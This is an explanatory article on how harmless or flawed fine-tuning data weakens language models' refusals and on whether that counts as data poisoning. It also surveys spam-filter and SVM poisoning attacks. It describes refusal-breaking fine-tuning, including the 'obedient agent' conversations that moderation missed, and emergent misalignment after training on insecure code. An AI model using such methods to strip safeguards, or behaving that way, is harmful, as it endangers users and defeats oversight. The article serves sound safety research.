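# Safety lost through benign or flawed fine-tuning data, and whether it counts as poisoning

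## Fine-tuning, refusals and harm that no one intended

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to a particular use. Companies fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give a general assistant a house style or a technical specialty. Since 2023, researchers have found that routine fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, even when the people who ran the training meant no harm and had no reason to expect any.

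Suppose a firm takes a chat model that refuses to explain how to smuggle drugs onto a commercial flight and fine-tunes it on a few thousand polite, accurate customer-support transcripts, none of which mentions drugs or flights. The new model might handle refunds better but also answer the smuggling question. This example is hypothetical, but fine-tuning on general-purpose question-and-answer data has had this effect in experiments. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported it in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They warned of a similar case in which the developer of a chatbot for high-school students trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions.

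Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code containing security holes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a network of numerical parameters, or weights, that a developer trains to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions of tokens of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may write another question. Developers therefore follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with good responses.

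*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out that optimising a model only for helpfulness can increase its compliance with harmful requests. Developers therefore add safety training. They may show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or they may use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare candidate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The result is an aligned model, one that helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. However, the model may also learn to reject harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Researchers call these errors false refusals.

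A provider can put filters around a model, but the model itself has no separate component that enforces refusals. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

### What supervised fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions from the developer), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Qi and colleagues write the objective for $m$ such examples as

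$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the aligned model and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to them. Minimising the negative sum is the same as maximising the summed log-probability of the target answers. Because a model writes one token at a time, an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. If training raises the probability of one target token from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls by about 1.6.

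The sum includes only the firm's own examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines a benign fine-tuning dataset as one with no harmful content and no refusal demonstrations. Without refusals among the targets, a change to the weights that improves the support answers but also makes the model answer the smuggling question incurs no penalty under this objective. This explains why the training procedure gives no warning when refusals weaken, but not why they weaken.

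Many developers avoid changing all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, called adapters, whose products are added to the weights of chosen layers. Methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of the parameters, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

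Customers can fine-tune a model without access to its weights. They upload a file, and the provider runs the training. In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune their models or had announced plans to. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

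Any damage from fine-tuning is in the customer's new model, while the model the provider tested is unchanged. For this reason, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, consider whoever did the fine-tuning usually best placed to measure or repair the damage. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, suspect that most well-intentioned developers do not know they are deploying a model with reduced safety.

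### How researchers score safety

The usual test puts a fixed set of harmful requests to the model and counts how often it gives an unsafe answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* writes this count, the attack success rate, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful requests, $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and the bracket contributes 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. Other papers report a harmfulness rate or a compliance rate built in much the same way. Qi and colleagues wrote a set of 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, from malware to tailored financial advice.

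Most of the difficulty is in the judge, the method used to decide whether an answer is safe. The simplest kind is refusal matching, a text search for stock phrases. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) lists the phrases used in its search, among them "i cannot", "as an ai", "my purpose" and "it is not appropriate". When researchers use such a list to score safety, they count any answer without a listed phrase as harmful compliance, meaning that the model answered a harmful request it should have refused.

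Refusal matching produces both false positives and false negatives. Qi and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and it wrote one concluding that no such link exists. The article contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword search flagged it as harmful. Another answer gave instructions for knocking a company's website offline, then called such attacks illegal and unethical. The search marked this answer as safe because "illegal" and "unethical" were on its keyword list.

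They preferred to have a second language model, GPT-4, judge the answers instead of refusal matching. They gave it the provider's usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide from 1 to 5, and defined the harmfulness rate as the share of answers that scored 5. Its agreement with human raters was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained for one pass through a harmless instruction dataset, refusal matching flagged 44.6% of its answers and the GPT-4 judge flagged 31.8%. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on ten openly harmful examples, matching flagged fewer answers than the judge (77.0% against 88.8%), so no fixed correction converts one measure into the other.

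Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applying eight evaluators from published papers to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an attack that appends adversarial text to the prompt. Depending on the evaluator, the success rate on a given model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Part of the spread came from error, as when one moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Part came from different definitions of harm, since some evaluators count any answer that does not refuse and others count only text that could plausibly hurt someone. The cutoff also matters. On one set of 1-to-5 scores, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Qi and colleagues also counted only 5s, so their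 harmfulness rates reflect a strict standard.

Fine-tuning can also make safety harder to measure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then replied to harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of those replies unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the classifier's results made this look like a loss of safety.

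Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning run with different random seeds and got compliance rates from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case, though all their runs ended well above the original model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the same Canadian institute, got more mixed results with other datasets and a different evaluator. The share of one model's answers that were flagged fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence, but a large gap is more reliable. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators scored a technique that suppresses refusal inside the network at least 58 points higher than the prompt attack.

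Even a perfect refusal score would miss some failures. Seth and colleagues warn that a model may have a high refusal rate because it refuses indiscriminately, and they track refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests as a separate error. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that, after training on harmless data such as emotional-support conversations, could no longer judge when personal information should stay private. These models still did well on standard safety benchmarks, so a support firm that ran only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

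### Lost refusals and emergent misalignment

The smuggling answer and the praise for dictators are different failures, though commentators often conflate them. In the first, the user asks for something dangerous and the model no longer refuses. In the second, the model introduces the harm in response to a harmless request. Researchers call the second failure emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions after training on a narrow set of flawed answers.

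Loss of refusals and emergent misalignment call for different tests. The blogger yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, contrasts a request for help in starting an Ebola outbreak, typical of refusal benchmarks, with a remark like "hey I feel bored", the kind of prompt that reveals emergent misalignment. The two failures also don't always go together. yongzx notes that the models Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code were more likely to refuse harmful requests than comparison models trained to comply with them, but behaved worse overall.

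Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, call the two failures related but distinct and set three conditions for the second failure. Fine-tuning must have caused an increase in misaligned behaviour. Both the prompt and the bad content must fall outside the subject of the training data, so if a model was trained on bad medical advice, more bad medical advice does not count. The change must also be a real change in behaviour, not incoherent output from a damaged model. They check the first condition by training another model on the same prompts with good answers, wherever such a control exists. For the second condition, they drop test items that share the training data's subject, such as requests for malware when the training data was insecure code.

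The failures still can't be separated completely. For four of the eight behaviours in their benchmark, including dangerous content and hate speech, the prompts invite the harm and a refusal counts as good conduct, so a model that had merely stopped refusing would score badly. This is partly why Domingues and colleagues report refusal rates alongside the other scores.

### Content, flaws and intent

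The training data in the two opening cases also differed. The support transcripts were benign data, with harmless requests and answers that were correct for their purpose. The insecure code was flawed data, meaning that its answers are wrong, unsafe or corner-cutting, whether or not anyone intended that. Whether an answer is flawed depends on what the user asked for, so vulnerable code is a bad answer for a customer who wants working software but a good one for a teacher who wants an example of a vulnerability. Betley and colleagues ran a control in which nearly the same code appeared as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared.

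The presence of harmful content in fine-tuning data does not show whether anyone meant to weaken the model's safety. Safety training uses harmful requests, paired with refusals. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, wrote ten conversations to break a model's refusals, and succeeded, though the conversations only show the model adopting the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and cheerfully carrying out innocent instructions. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged a single example. The researchers also suggested that an attacker could search ordinary datasets for the ones that happen to weaken safety most. A careful firm could choose one of these same datasets for its quality.

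| Training data | Harmful content? | Flawed answers? | Damage intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate support transcripts | No | No | No |
| Instruction data an attacker selects because it weakens refusals | No | No | Yes |
| Code whose security holes a team overlooked | Not overtly | Yes | No |
| Similar code, requested for a security course | Not overtly | No | No |
| Harmful requests paired with refusals | In the requests | No | No |
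| Harmful requests paired with full answers, used to break a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Computer security researchers had terms for damage done through training data well before chatbots existed. A causative attack influences what a system learns from, and data poisoning is the case in which an adversary inserts or alters training examples. Researchers who study fine-tuning have borrowed some of these terms, a little uneasily. Fraser and colleagues put quotation marks around the word "attack" when the data is benign, and papers report an attack success rate even for models that nobody attacked. The support firm and the careless coding team made their models less safe by influencing what they learned, but there was no adversary in either case. Do the security terms describe a kind of damage, which could happen by accident, or something that an attacker does?

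## Attack categories for machine learning, 2004 to 2012

The term "causative attack" comes from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors in the 2000s. An intrusion detector monitors a network or computer and flags activity that looks like a break-in. Experts originally wrote the detection rules by hand, but these often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers began building detectors that learned from examples of normal and hostile traffic. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what an adversary could do by supplying some of those examples.

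Adversaries get this chance because the systems keep learning. Spammers change their wording, so a filter that stops training soon falls behind. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that retrains its filter, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. Anyone who can email the organisation can then add to its training data. The paper calls this the contamination assumption.

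In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used "attack" more narrowly than many researchers did. They reserved it for attempts against the learning system itself, such as trying to make it learn the wrong thing. They called a worm's attempt to take over a mail server an intrusion, because its target is the server.

### Three ways to classify an attack

The taxonomy has three axes, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which change what the system learns, from exploratory attacks, which exploit mistakes it already makes. For example, misspelling a word to get past a trained spam filter is an exploratory attack. Security violation concerns the kind of error. In an integrity violation, harmful input gets through (a false negative). In an availability violation, the system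 blocks legitimate input (a false positive), often so much of it that people can't work normally. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few messages to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of messages.

In a causative integrity attack, a spammer influences what the filter learns before sending the real advert. If the advert will read "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer first sends harmless emails that use the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that scores each word separately can't tell these apart. If it learns that the harmless version is legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to pass the advert. The attack fails if the spammer sends the advert before the filter retrains, and it works less well for words like "Viagra" that already count heavily as signs of spam.

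In a causative availability attack on a spam filter, the attacker puts ordinary words into messages that the filter will learn as spam. The filter then counts those words against legitimate mail that contains them.

| Causative attacks on a spam filter | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the filter blocks legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid |
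| Indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of many versions of a spam message | Train the filter to block normal mail in general |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar weakness in an intrusion detector that learns the usual pattern of traffic across a network and flags abnormal surges. An attacker who plans to flood one route can add junk traffic to it during training, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. In a variant called boiling frog poisoning, the attacker increases the junk traffic by a fixed percentage each week. At growth rates of 5% or 15%, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. Rates of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but were stealthier.

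### Influence, control and the role of the attacker

Barreno and colleagues defined causative attacks differently in their two papers. In 2006 they wrote that these attacks "alter the training process through influence over the training data", and in 2010 that they "influence learning with control over training data". "Influence" is the looser word because people can influence data without meaning to, while "control" suggests someone who can choose what goes in. Read in isolation, the 2006 definition would more easily cover a firm that weakened its own chat model with a harmless dataset.

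However, the change in wording probably means little. In 2006 the same researchers also wrote of an adversary with "some measure of control" over training, and in 2010 they counted "a small biasing influence" on the data among an attacker's possible powers. Huang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2006 paper, returned to the 2006 wording. The definition of availability changed more. In 2006 an availability attack caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable, whereas the 2010 definition emphasized false positives. Huang and colleagues restored the broader definition and added privacy violations, in which an adversary extracts confidential information from the learner.

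The framework assumes an attacker. Barreno and colleagues base their 2010 analysis on security goals and a threat model, which they define as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. The goals also refer to attackers. The integrity goal is to stop them from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to stop them from interfering with normal operation. For example, a virus author wants a false negative, while a dishonest merchant may want false positives that block a competitor's customers.

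They also give the attacker and the defender each a cost function, which assigns a number to each possible label for each input. For simplicity, they assume that any loss to the defender is a similar gain to the attacker. They say their arguments also apply to other cost functions, so the two sides' interests need not be exactly opposed, but they add that parties with aligned goals would not be adversaries.

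Specificity also depends on intent, because Barreno and colleagues define it by how specific "the attacker's intention" is. An accident may spoil one kind of output or many, but nobody intended either result. The security violation axis is the easiest to apply when there is no attacker, since an engineer can count false negatives and false positives without knowing their cause.

### The causative game

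Barreno and colleagues model a causative attack as a game between the attacker and the defender:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$, which turns a dataset into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures: $A_T$, which affects the training data, and $A_E$, which affects the data the classifier will face later.
3. $A_T$ determines a training distribution $P_T$, which supplies the training set $X$.
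4. The defender's algorithm produces a classifier, $f = H(X)$.
5. $A_E$, which may depend on both $X$ and $f$, determines an evaluation distribution $P_E$, which supplies the evaluation set $E$.
6. The players add up the cost of the classifier's decisions on $E$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true label, $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it, and $C$ is the cost of that combination.

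In the watch advert example, $H$ is the filter's learning algorithm, $A_T$ sends the reordered messages, $f$ is the filter after retraining, and $A_E$ sends the advert itself. The defender incurs a loss if $f$ labels the advert legitimate. An attacker need not use both $A_T$ and $A_E$, and in some causative attacks can affect only the training data.

The exploratory game has no $A_T$, so the attacker can only look for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. A causative attacker can also make the classifier worse. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that training data and later data come from the same distribution. An attacker with some control over either can violate this assumption.

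The game also includes two assumptions that suit a mail filter better than a chatbot. Barreno and colleagues consider only binary classification, in which every input is either harmful or benign, and they say that extending their error analysis to more classes is not straightforward. They also assume that the learner can obtain the true labels of its training data, perhaps because people have sorted the messages by hand. A chatbot writes open-ended text, and Wan and colleagues found that published evaluators disagree about which answers are harmful.

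### How much corrupted data does it take?

Barreno and colleagues let the attacker control anything from a small part of the training data to all of it. They cite a limit that Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) for the probably approximately correct learning model. In this model, a learner must find, with high probability, a rule whose error rate is below a target $\varepsilon$, whatever distribution the examples come from. Kearns and Li apply the target separately to positive and negative examples, so a spam filter with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ would have to miss fewer than 5% of spam messages and wrongly flag fewer than 5% of legitimate ones.

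Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability $\beta$ that it gets a corrupted one. An adversary with unlimited computing power may choose what the corrupted example contains. The adversary can prevent learning if

$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is $0.05/1.05 \approx 0.0476$, so corrupting about 4.8% of the examples is enough. More data or a faster computer would not help, because the limit applies to every learning algorithm.

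The proof uses two different rules that can produce identical training data. In a spam example, there are four kinds of message, $u$, $v$, $w$ and $x$. Under rule 1, $u$ and $v$ are spam. Under rule 2, $v$ and $w$ are spam, so the rules disagree only about $u$ and $w$. Kearns and Li choose distributions in which these two kinds are rare. Under rule 1, $u$ makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of spam and $w$ a share $\varepsilon$ of legitimate mail. Under rule 2, $w$ makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of spam and $u$ a share $\varepsilon$ of legitimate mail.

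Now suppose rule 1 is true and the learner asks for examples of spam. The adversary inserts $w$ at every opportunity, so the learner sees $w$ with probability $\beta$ and $u$ with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$. If rule 2 is true, the adversary inserts $u$ instead, and the two probabilities swap. The learner sees the same data in both cases when

$$\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$$

which rearranges to $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The adversary plays the same trick with examples of legitimate mail. The learner then has to guess between the rules, and whichever it picks will miss the error target if the other is true.

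This is a worst case, since the distribution of messages, like the adversary, is chosen to make learning hard. Kearns and Li also found that learning is still possible with less corruption. If $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$ and the sample is large enough, any rule that fits the sample nearly as well as possible will probably meet the target, although finding one may take an impractical amount of computation. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that threshold is 1.25%.

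The adversary in this theorem need not be a person. Kearns and Li motivate their work with an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and hardware errors. They treat the errors as malicious to avoid assuming that real errors take a convenient form. Barreno and colleagues list the theorem among work on causative attacks, but it describes the most damage that corruption from any source could do. Accidental errors would have to fall in a very unlucky pattern to do as much.

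A real filter can fail with much less corruption. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes starts by giving each word $w$ a score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate emails that do. The filter smooths these scores, combines the most informative ones and labels the message legitimate, unsure or spam.

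In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of words. The victim's filter trains on them as spam and then treats every word in them as stronger evidence of spam. Suppose a training set has 5,000 emails of each type, and a rare word has appeared in five legitimate emails and no spam. Its spam score before smoothing is 0. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises the score to 0.95. The same attack would raise the score of a common word, one that had appeared in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, only from 0.09 to 0.23.

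Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000, so the attacker controlled about 1% of the messages. When the 90,000 words in the attack emails came from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. They also tested a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block a specific email by guessing some of its words. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed correctly, this attack changed the filter's decision on 60% of the target messages.

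The 1% figure understates the size of the dictionary attack because the attack emails were very long. At 204 emails, or 2% of the training messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. Still, 1% is below the 1.25% at which some learner could meet a 5% error target in Kearns and Li's model. This suggests that the attack worked because of how SpamBayes scores words, not because of a general limit on learning.

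The labels in this experiment were also correct, since the attack emails were spam and the victim trained on them as spam. The damage came from the words in the emails. Someone who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong, just as moderation tools flagged nothing in the "obedient agent" conversations that Qi and colleagues wrote.

### Poisoning as a crafted attack

Researchers were already using "poisoning" loosely by 2012, when *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov) defined it as a causative attack that injects "specially crafted attack points" into the training data. This definition is narrower than Barreno and colleagues' category, because someone has to design the data as well as influence it. A randomly mislabelled example would not count, even if it did the same damage.

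Their own attack shows what crafting a point can involve. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as it can between them. The attacker wants to add one training point $x_c$, with a fixed label, that makes the machine as inaccurate as possible. To measure the damage, the attacker collects $m$ further examples and tries to maximise the machine's loss on them:

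$$\max_{x_c} L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left(1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\right)_+$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the machine after training with the extra point, $y_k$ is the true label of example $x_k$ (either $+1$ or $-1$), and the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. An example adds to the loss if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

The attacker starts by copying a genuine point from one class and flipping its label. After retraining the machine with this point, the attacker calculates which way to move the point to increase the loss fastest, moves it a small step in that direction and repeats the process. The attacker stops when another step would barely increase the loss.

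Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the full training set. They concede that knowing the training set is usually unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data from the same source instead. Attackers usually can't edit an existing training database, but they can often contribute to it. For example, security researchers gather malware samples from web repositories and from decoy computers called honeypots, where an attacker could leave a crafted sample.

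### Bad data without an attacker

Training data could also harm these systems when nobody was attacking. While testing a defence that rejects training emails that reduce accuracy, Barreno and colleagues found that some ordinary emails seemed to harm SpamBayes more than they helped it. They suggested that these emails might happen to share some characteristics with attack emails.

Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, modeled one kind of accidental error, random classification noise, in which each example independently has probability $\eta$ of getting the wrong label. For an important class of logical formulas, they gave an efficient algorithm that works whenever $\eta$ is below one half. A learner with a 5% error target can therefore tolerate nearly 50% random errors for some kinds of rule, but less than 4.8% malicious errors.

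Random errors are easier to handle than malicious ones because they don't all mislead the learner in the same way. If a filter trains on 1,000 copies of a spam message and 30% of the labels are randomly wrong, about 700 copies still have the right label. An adversary would concentrate the errors where the learner has the least evidence. But Kearns and Li showed that for almost any class of rules, a learner that sees only positive examples loses this advantage. It can't tolerate a noise rate of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more, even if the errors are random.

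Theorists still make this distinction. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way, with "adversarial" noise. Benign noise in this sense produces wrong labels, whereas benign fine-tuning data has correct answers.

Statisticians had a more general model. In the contamination model associated with Peter Huber, most observations come from a known distribution $\Phi$, while a share $\gamma$ comes from an unknown distribution $G$:

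$$F = (1-\gamma)\Phi + \gamma G$$

The unknown part can represent typing errors, broken instruments or sabotage. Suppose 99 thermometers read 20 degrees and a faulty one reads 2,020. The mean is 40 degrees, but the median is still 20. Statisticians compare methods by their breakdown point, the share of the data that must be bad to push the result arbitrarily far from the truth. For a mean, a single bad reading is enough, while for a median about half the readings must be bad.

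Barreno and colleagues recommend robust statistics as a source of defences against causative attacks. They explain that statisticians assume the unknown source is adversarial to put a bound on its effect. As in Kearns and Li's theorem, the adversary represents the worst case, so the bound holds whether or not anyone intends harm.

Engineers who studied dependable systems classified problems by motive. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as the delivery of incorrect service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. They called a human-made fault malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm, and nonmalicious otherwise. Nonmalicious faults can be nondeliberate or deliberate. A nondeliberate fault comes from a mistake that the person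 is unaware of making. A deliberate one comes from a bad decision, often a compromise to save money, preserve performance or make a system easier to use.

They also separate accidents from incompetence, which can be individual or organisational. When the consequences are serious, they expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether incompetence was to blame.

This scheme covers both kinds of careless fine-tuning described earlier. If a team trains a model on code without noticing the security holes in it, the fault is nondeliberate. The firm with the support transcripts chose its data on purpose but didn't foresee the effect on refusals, so its fault is deliberate but nonmalicious. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise deliberate, nonmalicious faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. They also point out that attackers can exploit nonmalicious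 faults, and that a typical software exploit uses a flaw that a programmer introduced by mistake.

Intrusion detection researchers had to deal with accidental contamination in practice. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) is about anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything else. Recordings of real traffic contain past attacks, rare but legitimate items and traces of misconfigured equipment, and they are too large to clean by hand. Cretu and colleagues wrote that an attack in the training data "poisons" the model, because the detector learns to treat it as normal and then misses similar attacks.

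Biggio and colleagues' later definition would exclude many of these cases. A worm's author may have wanted only to infect servers, without knowing that a detector would learn from the traffic. In Barreno and colleagues' 2006 terms, such a worm is an intrusion and not an attack on the learner. But it has the same effect on the detector as a causative integrity attack, since harmful input gets through.

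To clean the data, Cretu and colleagues divided about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a small model on each slice. The models then voted on every packet (a small unit of network data):

$$\mathrm{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_{j,i}$$

$L_{j,i}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies packet $P_j$ as abnormal and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is that model's weight, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. A worm active for only one afternoon would affect only a few of the models, and the others would classify its packets as abnormal. Cretu and colleagues removed packets that scored above a threshold and trained the final detector on the rest. In their experiments, this increased the average detection rate fivefold.

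The vote depends on how unusual a packet is, not where it came from, so it can also remove harmless data such as the random parts of web cookies. It can't remove an attack that continues through most of the recording, because most of the models will have learned to accept it. To handle such attacks, and attackers who deliberately mislead the detector at one site, Cretu and colleagues proposed that several networks share their models of abnormal traffic. Each network could then recheck its training data for traffic that another had found abnormal.

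## Harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals, from 2023

In August 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and screened their training files for harmful content. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 models the month before, and its user guide suggested fine-tuning to adapt them to a product. Screening makes sense if harmful data is the main danger and fine-tuning on harmless data preserves a model's safeguards. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as a common assumption.

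In October 2023, Qi and colleagues published the first experiments on whether fine-tuning a model on harmless data weakens its refusals. A neural network that trains on a new task often gets worse at an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and they thought a model might forget its refusals in the same way. Further training on helpfulness alone could also make a model more compliant.

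### The first experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, themselves. They chose two popular instruction datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 requests with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. They also used a third dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, to train Llama-2 to discuss images.

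The researchers trained each model for one pass through the data. For Llama-2, they followed the official recipe, and they used the same system prompt before and after training so that it couldn't affect the comparison. They then gave each model their 330 harmful requests. The table shows the harmfulness rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
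| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Llama-2 fully complied with one of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and with 53 afterwards. Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples did much more damage, raising the rate of full compliance to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2.

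The smallest increase in the table is 11.5 points, for Llama-2 on Dolly. That result is not very secure on its own, because Fraser and colleagues saw differences of up to nine points from changing only the random seed. But the rate rose in all five cases, usually by much more than nine points.

In every fine-tuning run on benign data, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Because this held for both models and all the datasets, Qi and colleagues doubted that it was noise. They suggested that developers' safety data might cover these categories less thoroughly, or that the cause might lie in the pretraining text.

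These categories also differ in seriousness, but the harmfulness rate gives them equal weight, so a campaign leaflet counts as much as working malware. Economic harm includes promoting gambling, and political campaigning includes writing campaign material in bulk. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both, while Meta's had no matching rule.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca also lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general chatbot ability, from 8.00 to 6.68 out of 10. Qi and colleagues expected some decline, since OpenAI had already trained the model on high-quality instructions and human feedback. They used Alpaca as a stand-in for the data that ordinary customers might upload, but a firm that fine-tunes on a few thousand carefully written support transcripts might get a different result.

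### Aggressive training settings

Careless training could have caused some of the damage. Two settings matter most here. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. Qi and colleagues varied both while training Llama-2 on Alpaca, and got these harmfulness rates:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
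|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The official recipe uses the lower learning rate and a batch size of 128. Raising the learning rate and shrinking the batch increased the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 46.4%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the changed settings produce larger and less stable updates. Smaller batches also mean more updates. One pass through their version of Alpaca takes about 390 updates with batches of 128 and about 3,100 with batches of 16.

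Aggressive settings therefore made the problem much worse, but they don't explain why it appeared under the official recipe. Customers fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo controlled only the number of epochs, so aggressive settings can't explain those results either, unless OpenAI's own settings were aggressive.

Both models had a lower harmfulness rate after five epochs of Alpaca than after one. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. For Llama-2 it was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. The drop may not mean that the refusals came back. Qi and colleagues think the models probably overfitted, meaning they learned the training examples too closely, and so became worse at writing any answer, including a harmful one.

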